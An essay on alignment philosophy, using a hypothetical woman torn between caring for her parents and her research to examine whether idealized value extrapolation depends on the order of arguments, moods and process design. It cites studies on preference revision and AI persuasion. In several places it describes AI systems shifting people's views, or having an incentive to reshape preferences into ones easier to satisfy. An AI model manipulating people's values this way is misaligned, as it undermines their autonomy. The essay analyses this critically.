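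The last two rows show that online participants were as willing to revise their choices to fit the reverse of independence as to fit independence itself. So at least some revisions probably reflect confusion, or a habit of following whatever rule is on the screen.

Better reasoners didn't clearly favour the principle either. Among people who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped it. Among above-average scorers, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the principle. The test is a crude measure, but this is some evidence against assuming that a person who *thought better* would always side with their principles.

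In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data, giving less weight to people with many violations. They tested whether people, when revising, followed each principle more readily than its reverse, and found this for only two of the six, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The other comparisons may have had too little data. For example, so few people endorsed the reverse of consistency that there were only seven violations of the reverse to compare.

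Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, testing only the irrelevant alternatives principle. Participants who had endorsed and violated the principle changed their choices to correct an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the reverse rule. The effect therefore seems real, but much smaller than in the original laboratory experiment. About half the participants also endorsed the reverse rule, so many may not have understood what they were endorsing.

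Herweg and colleagues object instead that absurd reverse rules may have made the real principles look better than they are, and that people also need a chance to see why they might reject a principle. In one of their examples, a computer draws a number from 1 to 100 to decide what each lottery pays. The first lottery has a 20% chance of paying €30 and a 42% chance of paying €9. The second has the same chance of paying €30 but only a 38% chance of paying €9, so dominance favours the first. But for 20 of the numbers, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to miss out like that might knowingly violate dominance and take the second lottery.

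Herweg and colleagues let people revise all their decisions about a principle together, including those that already fitted it. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the principle, and as intentional if the person kept violating the principle and ended up rejecting it. Nearly 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. Almost half the participants could be clearly classified. Of these, 52% intentionally violated at least one principle, 24% made only mistakes, and 24% never violated any.

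In two other experiments, which Herweg and colleagues discuss, Humphrey and Kruse gave people arguments about the particular choices they had made. These people often stood by their choices too. By contrast, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found that 596 Cornell students became more consistent when they reconsidered hypothetical retirement investments. On average, the students moved closer to almost all the principles tested.

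Together, the experiments suggest that people readily correct some inconsistencies but stand by others, especially when they have a reason, such as avoiding regret. How many people revise depends heavily on the principle and how the researchers present it, so it is hard to defend a general claim that people abandon their conflicts once they see them.

### From lotteries to Ana

Someone who endorses a principle and then violates it is a little like Ana, who is divided about her ambition. Both have a view about how they should choose but also feel drawn to choose differently. In the experiments, people who saw the clash didn't always resolve it, and some gave up the principle rather than change their choice.

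But the subjects spent about an hour on lotteries worth a few dollars, which is far from ideal reflection about a whole life. All the prizes were money, so nobody had to compare two different kinds of value. Subjects also didn't have to explain a changed choice to their family.

More importantly, the conflict between Care and Work doesn't have to violate any of these principles. Ana's choices could be consistent if *k* were 1, in which case she would split her time, or if *k* were 3, in which case she would stay near her parents. An AI could remove every inconsistency from her choices without finding out which value of *k* she ought to have.

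If Ana says on Sunday that she will stay and on Thursday that she will go, though nothing else has changed, she violates consistency. She would probably want to correct this, as most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did. But consistency only requires her two answers to match, so she could change either one.

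## Whether the way reflection is run decides which part wins

The last argument Ana hears may affect which of her two answers she changes. Suppose she starts with a weight of 0.5 on Care and 0.5 on Work, and hears one argument for each. Care's argument moves her weight on Care 60% of the way to 1, and Work's moves it 60% of the way to 0. If she hears Care's argument first, her weight on Care rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.32. If she hears Work's first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68.

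| | Care's argument first | Work's argument first |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight on Care | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Stay near her parents | 3.20 | 6.80 |
| Take the post abroad | 6.80 | 3.20 |
| Split her time | 6.68 | 6.32 |
| Do neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the weighted sum, the first Ana goes abroad and the second stays home, though both heard only the same two arguments.

This example doesn't model a real mind, since the 60% is arbitrary and real people remember earlier arguments and sometimes notice that one is swaying them. If first impressions stick, so that the second argument moves Ana only 10% of the way, the result reverses. Hearing Care first then gives 0.72 and she stays, while hearing Work first gives 0.28 and she goes. Both versions assume only that an argument's effect depends on the hearer's state, which is enough to make Ana's reflection path dependent without lies, factual errors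 or weakness of will.

With the original 60%, the order of the arguments affects the result more than Ana's starting point does. If she started out caring only about her parents and heard Work's argument last, she would end with a weight of 0.40 on Care. If she started out caring only about her research and heard Care's argument last, she would end with 0.60.

### Marcello's objection

In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a person's morality includes both the values they hold now and the arguments that would sway them. On this view, their present values approximate the ones they would hold after hearing all the arguments, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

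In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics, a commenter named Marcello doubted that value extrapolation would be coherent at all. People have to hear arguments one after another, and small differences along the way could grow. Even "the mood you were in upon hearing them" could influence which arguments you came to trust. If Ana trusts the first argument she hears about duty, it will probably affect how she interprets the next one.

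Yudkowsky's answer was the agreement rule, which specifies what the AI should do once it has found that Ana's endpoints differ. But the AI can't find that out from a single run, so the rule protects her only if someone has already decided which variations to try.

Yudkowsky had conceded much of the point in 2004. He wrote that if Fred took years of crash education to design an AI, the program he wrote would depend on how events went, and the resulting AIs would probably differ too. He also accepted that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard. He suggested that the AI could look for an endpoint that obviously stood out, perhaps by predicting what humane philosophers would think of the whole range. If none did, his response was "okay. Whatever", provided that people ended up somewhere nice to live.

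He pointed out that small things have large effects anyway. A bird singing outside the programmers' window or a few lines in a webcomic might change humanity's future. Similarly, Ana may have become a scientist because of one good teacher, and nobody thinks this makes her love of research fake.

But unlike the bird, the AI can predict what its choices will do. If it knows that Ana will stay when Care's argument comes last, then putting that argument last amounts to deciding that she stays. It is also easier for the settled Anas to say "whatever" than for the present one, because each settled Ana is happy with her own endpoint, while the present Ana still cares about the thing she would stop caring about.

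### How a process can favour one part

The order of arguments can matter over a lifetime as well as an afternoon. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Evidence order bias*, a podcast conversation, the economist Robin Hanson describes the temptation to keep a first hypothesis even when later evidence contradicts it. Someone who met the same evidence in the opposite order would be tempted toward the opposite conclusion. He considers whether childhood might be the largest example, since people absorb what they learn when young and give later reversals less weight. This is an observation rather than an experiment, but if it is right, an AI that carefully alternates its arguments to the adult Ana starts about thirty years late, because her family has already made Care's case.

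A commenter on Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) objects that no human brain can hold all the knowledge in the universe, so the AI has to choose what to tell a person as well as when. A hundred heartwarming stories might make the commenter care more about others, and a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make them care less, even if all the stories were true. Working out what Ana would want if she *knew more* therefore requires choosing what she learns, and that choice could favour one part of her even if it contained no errors.

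Mood and setting raise a similar problem. If worry is how Ana notices that her father has stopped going out, then modelling her as perfectly calm, the seemingly obvious choice, might give Care too little influence when she compares the two lives. An anxious Ana might overrate every risk to him, which would favour Care too much. The AI could model her in several moods, but it would still have to decide how often each one counts.

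The AI also has to decide when to stop. If it keeps alternating the two arguments from the illustration, Ana never settles. Her weight on Care soon swings between about 0.71 after Care's argument and 0.29 after Work's, so she stays if the AI stops after Care's argument and goes if it stops after Work's. Splitting her time has the highest total only before she has heard either argument. A real person would get bored long before this pattern emerged, and the reflection would end then.

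The people around Ana while she reflects may also help one side. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include other people partly because he hopes to capture social forces "contributing to niceness". That is a reasonable aim for a superintelligence, but it may not be neutral for Ana, because most people would sooner call a woman nice for looking after her parents than for finishing an experiment. If the AI surrounds her with people who make her nicer, Care may win because of what "nice" usually means.

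Extra computing power could also help some parts of a person more than others. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar consider an AI that learns a model of the whole person and then gives everything in the model more computing power. What the AI learns may depend on what is easy to represent, and the extra power may amplify the person's goals, decision process and world model by different amounts. They warn that the result may depend much more on these effects than on what the person originally wanted.

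The advantage they see for parts with simple values could also appear in an internal market, where the parts would use computation as currency. Complicated values might instead come under pressure to become simpler. For example, Ana's care might survive as "visit twice a month", which an AI can easily check but which leaves out most of what she meant.

### Armstrong's seven steps

Armstrong's series of increasingly compassionate selves first appeared in the 2013 post. It begins with the real Armstrong, who wants to value other people more. His successor becomes perfectly impartial between humans and starts to care more about animals. The third can't see why humans should count for more, and gives equal concern to every sentient creature. The fourth finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to all living things. The fifth sees that viruses blur the boundary of life, and decides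 to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. The sixth finds some worth in everything. The seventh is distressed that animals eat one another and damage valuable rocks, so he sets out to destroy all life and leave the remaining objects undisturbed.

Armstrong claims only that this could happen, not that it would. He also doesn't give the last self authority just because it grew out of the first. He is fairly sure that torture could make him accept any values, so the fact that a process started with him proves little. An imagined objector replies that Armstrong would reach these values by a path he wanted to follow. Armstrong takes this as a warning that he will have to change the path, though he isn't sure whether to give up becoming more altruistic, altering his own motives, or learning more.

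The story is usually read as being about extreme values, but it can also be read as being about parts of a person. At each step, the wish to be more impartial determines what the next Armstrong is like. If the first one also loved particular friends more than strangers, that love never influences the outcome. Ana's two wishes about herself could work similarly, with whichever is granted first weakening the case for the other. If the AI grants her wish for less guilt first, she has less reason to think her ambition selfish, and may no longer want it reduced. If it grants her wish for less ambition first, the post abroad tempts her less, and she may stop seeing her guilt as a problem.

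Yudkowsky replied to the post with a joke that raises a serious difficulty. In the joke, he shows the series to a young AI as an example of what extrapolation shouldn't do, and the AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. In another commenter's continuation, the human isn't clever enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence, and the AI asks for the general rule that distinguishes safe upgrades from unsafe ones.

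The other commenters disagreed about which step was forbidden. One chose the first, because getting several steps right without knowing what you are doing would be a remarkable coincidence. Another chose the last, because the earlier ones at least have reasons behind them. A third objected to equal altruism towards all sentient creatures.

Several people suggested asking the original person for approval. In one version, each new self must make its case to the original Armstrong before continuing. In another, the AI refuses even a harmless first step if it would predictably lead somewhere he now finds objectionable. The commenter who proposed this acknowledged the drawback that a committed racist would never accept a less racist version of his own values, and suggested allowing only two or three steps at a time as a compromise.

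A further comment compares the first Armstrong to an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. The comment argues that he should get no vote on the conclusion until he has followed the arguments. In 2004, Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and gave a similar example. Many American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have questioned abolition if it led there. He thought a good future was guaranteed to include something that would horrify people today. He still considered appointing a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no.

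A Last Judge would offer some protection against the seventh Armstrong but would help Ana less. She could approve of both the contented daughter and the contented scientist, or reject both because each has lost something Ana loves. In either case, her answers would give the AI no way to choose between them.

In the comments, Armstrong worried that very different people might end up with the same values. If ten trillion moral starting points led to a thousand endpoints, he thought, this would show both that there was no single true morality and that the process was flawed. Another commenter questioned this, pointing out that problems often have far fewer good solutions than places to start looking for one.

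Both views are partly right. People who guess box A and people who guess box B all choose box B once they learn the diamond is there, and that is no objection to telling them. Ana's starting weight also stops mattering if she hears the two arguments over and over, but then the schedule determines the outcome instead. It is a warning sign if the starting point stops mattering and the AI can't say what new fact or reason made the difference.

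### What experiments have found

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers judged related cases affected them about as much as it affected other people, even though comparing cases is a large part of a moral philosopher's job. They tested more than 300 philosophers, a group of other academics and a group of people outside universities. In one pair of cases, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man in front of it, or by diverting it to a track where it will kill one person. People tend to judge the two acts more alike if they consider the pushing first.

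Schwitzgebel and Cushman then asked about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, roughly the view that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The order of the earlier cases also substantially influenced which principles the philosophers endorsed. This matters for extrapolation because principles are supposed to correct unreliable reactions, but here some of that unreliability carried over into the principles.

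Their follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), made some participants pause before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording, and the effects were no smaller among people who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it. But pausing during an online questionnaire is very different from the reflection Yudkowsky has in mind. The experiment also didn't show people both orders and ask them to reconcile their answers, which an AI could easily do.

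Counselling methods for people who are divided about their own lives come closer to Ana's case. William Miller and Gary Rose reviewed two of them in *Motivational Interviewing and Decisional Balance* (2015). In a decisional balance, the client explores the reasons for and against a change, such as drinking less, and the counsellor gives both sides equal attention. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for changing. Miller and Rose concluded that among ambivalent people, a decisional balance tends to reduce commitment to change, while motivational interviewing promotes it. Among people who have already decided to change, a decisional balance may strengthen their commitment.

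So giving both sides equal time can favour one of them. Suppose Ana lives near her parents and is undecided about leaving. Spending an hour listing the pros and cons may make her less inclined to go. If she had already decided to go, the same hour might make her more determined. This evidence can't settle which method an AI should use for her, because counsellors mostly want the client to change, often for good medical reasons, and the review is about commitment to a change, not about whether a person keeps both values.

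Conversation with an AI can shift opinions too. In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 Democrats and Republicans talk with a language model that leaned left, leaned right or was neutral. Some topics were obscure enough that few people would have had firm views on them. People who talked to a partisan model moved towards its views, even when those views were opposed to their own party's.

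*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports much larger experiments, with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So when a model aims to persuade, there is reason to doubt that the people who change their minds are usually better informed as a result.

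None of the experiments with philosophers or language models measured conflict within a person. Someone with no opinion about an obscure law is undecided but not torn. Ana has thought about her parents for years, so she might be harder to persuade than someone new to the topic. Or she might be easier to persuade, because she already accepts the arguments on both sides and an AI would only have to remind her of those on one side.

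### Drawing at random, or running every order

The forum writer orthonormal accepts that extrapolation could end in different places and finds this tolerable. Orthonormal imagines a thousand copies of Paul Christiano living together comfortably, without ageing, and discussing what an AI should do with the universe until a large majority supports some plan. Slightly different versions of this process might produce very different plans, and these need not be equally good. Orthonormal would still consider it a pretty good outcome if a random draw from such processes, honestly carried out, determined the future.

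This is convincing when the alternative is a disaster. None of Ana's runs ends with her abandoning her parents and despising science, so a random draw protects her from the worst results. A random draw is less attractive when all the runs are decent. Drawing between a run where she stays home and one where she goes abroad is the same as the coin toss, and both parts of her would rather she split her time.

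The AI could run the reflection in many different orders and look at all the results before acting. A comment under *The Meaning of Right*, apparently by Yudkowsky, suggests extrapolating one person into a spread of outcomes and looking for coherence within the spread. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly suggests keeping only what someone would want under almost any reasonable extrapolation.

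The spread across runs can show more than whether they agree. In the opening illustration, the Ana who ends up abroad scores going at 6.80 and splitting at 6.68, so she would hardly mind splitting. The Ana who ends up at home would lose a bit more by splitting, 0.48 points. Either would lose 3.60 points by living the other's life. No run recommends splitting, but it is the only option that both Anas find nearly as good as their own choice. An AI that reported only the two winning options would hide this.

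Someone still has to decide which arguments go into the runs. Ten arguments can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and an AI could average over a large random sample of them. With seven arguments for Care and three for Work, and the same 60% rule, Ana's average weight on Care would be about 0.7, enough to keep her at home. The result no longer depends on the order of the arguments, but it does depend on how many there are on each side. A designer could raise the count for Care by listing "they are lonely" and "they miss you" as separate arguments.

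Extra thinking power has the same effect. Suppose both parts begin with five arguments, and more thinking produces ten new ones for Work and none for Care. The average falls to 0.25, and Ana goes abroad. This may be correct if the ten are real discoveries about the value of her research. But Work might have more arguments only because its reasons are easier to put into words. Ana may have a single reason for wanting to be with her mother, which she can't divide into ten.

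The AI could weigh arguments by quality instead of counting them. This helps a lot with arguments about facts. But when an argument is about how much a mother's loneliness matters compared with a discovery, judging its quality is close to choosing the exchange rate *k*.

### Values that are not there yet

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann gives reasons to doubt that Ana had a true weight on Care, which each run measured with some error. In *1. Premise one* (2023), Ammann argues that human values are malleable. People are born without a complete picture of the world, so they sometimes face situations about which they have no values yet. When they form some, their values change, and it would be far-fetched to say that they had held every later value in a hidden form all along.

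In one of her examples, a child thinks all violence is atrocious. The child could become a pacifist, or could come to believe that the state must have a monopoly on force to keep violence down. An observer may be unsure which it will be because the child's future values are hidden, in which case better methods of extrapolation should converge on them. Or those values may not exist yet because they depend on what the child goes on to experience, and better methods would then only describe the range of possibilities more accurately.

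Ammann also distinguishes replacing a value from refining it. Clara first thinks that honesty means not knowingly saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out deceiving people without lying. She could reasonably have refined it in other ways, such as by working out when white lies are acceptable. Ana's wish to look after her parents herself could also be refined in different ways. It could come to mean being there every day, or being the one who knows them best and makes the important decisions with them. The first conflicts with a post abroad much more than the second does. So the way Ana reflects can affect what Care and Work each want, as well as which of them wins, and some refinements would leave little conflict between them.

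That is a hopeful possibility, but an AI could abuse it to end almost any conflict, by steering the person towards a less demanding interpretation of one of the values. Ana would sincerely say that she was still looking after her parents, even though she saw them only twice a year.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If values can change for good and bad reasons, an AI needs a way to tell the two apart. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An AI that froze Ana's present values to be safe would prevent legitimate changes too.

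Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how it comes about, not by the value that results. In her example, Daniel is bored by a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens to jazz for weeks until he loves it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joins a cult that worships it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Daniel steered his own change and could have stopped at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do either. Finley falls in love with jazz after an online service keeps recommending videos about it. Ammann finds this case mixed because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change and the service's owners had commercial reasons for what they showed.

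Yudkowsky makes a related distinction between arguments and pills in *The Meaning of Right*. If someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing would still be wrong, because a pill isn't an argument. Marcello's moods fall between the two. A mood can act like a mild pill and make Ana accept an argument she would reject after lunch. It can also help her see something, as when she realizes through grief how much she loves her father.

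Being able to stop is an imperfect test, because some worthwhile changes need a period when turning back is difficult. A person with depression may also agree to take a drug that will change what they care about in ways they can't yet imagine. In both cases, though, the person can choose beforehand with a fair idea of the risk.

The test is harder to apply to an extrapolation, because the real Ana isn't changing and the modelled Ana can't walk out unless the AI models her as free to. So the AI should at least let the modelled Ana choose her own books, question what she hears and end the process. That would exclude the cult, the pill and the friends who never mention their parents. It wouldn't exclude either order in the opening illustration, since an Ana who freely reads Care's argument on Monday and Work's on Tuesday has changed as legitimately as one who does the reverse. The test therefore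 rules out some paths but doesn't choose among the rest.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) formally model a person whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI does. An AI that treats those preferences as fixed may have an incentive to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for such a person and find that each either allows influence the person might not want or makes the AI too cautious.

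Their result doesn't prove that every definition has the same defect, but it fits Ana's case well. An AI that judges by her later values can justify what it does by making her a contented scientist, while one that judges only by her present values has to block changes she would be glad of. Carroll, commenting under the post by Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar, thought that following people's preferences about their own preferences might work most of the way and was more practical than trying to carry out CEV safely. He expected it to reach the same conceptual limits eventually. In Ana's case it would reach them quite early, because her wishes for less guilt and less ambition already conflict.

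### Could any process be neutral?

People might mean several incompatible things by a neutral process. They could mean one that preserves the balance between Care and Work that Ana started with. But that process would also preserve whatever her family taught her about being a good daughter, and it couldn't respond to good arguments, which are supposed to shift the balance.

Another candidate is equal treatment, where the AI gives each part the same time, the same number of arguments and an equal chance of the last word. This can still favor one part, even though it gives an average weight of 0.5 in the illustration. Miller and Rose found that even-handed discussion can weaken the commitment of someone who is considering a change, and equal time helps a part more if its case is easy to state. Equal treatment would also give Fred's hatred of Steve as many turns as his conscience.

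Or the AI could correct the inequalities, for example by giving Care extra help to put its reasons into words. But to know how much help was fair, the AI would need to know how strong Care's case would be if Care could express it properly, and if it already knew that, it would hardly need the process.

Some processes are still better than others. Both parts of Ana can object to hypnosis, lies, or a reading list compiled by the institute that wants to hire her. They may also be able to agree on a rule, such as tossing a coin for the last word, before either knows who will benefit. If they can't, the regress about procedures returns. And in some cases the process shouldn't be neutral. When Huck Finn is deciding whether to turn Jim in, a process that makes him look closely at what slavery does to people rightly favours his sympathy over his principle.

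For Ana, where neither side is a mistake, the AI can at least test whether the way it runs the reflection changes her answer. It can vary the order in which she hears the two sides, her mood, the company she is in, and when the reflection stops. If staying wins in nearly every version, her conflict was probably less even than she thought. If the winner depends on who speaks last, the AI can tell her so before she chooses, so that she knows to distrust any certainty she feels on the way home from her mother's house.
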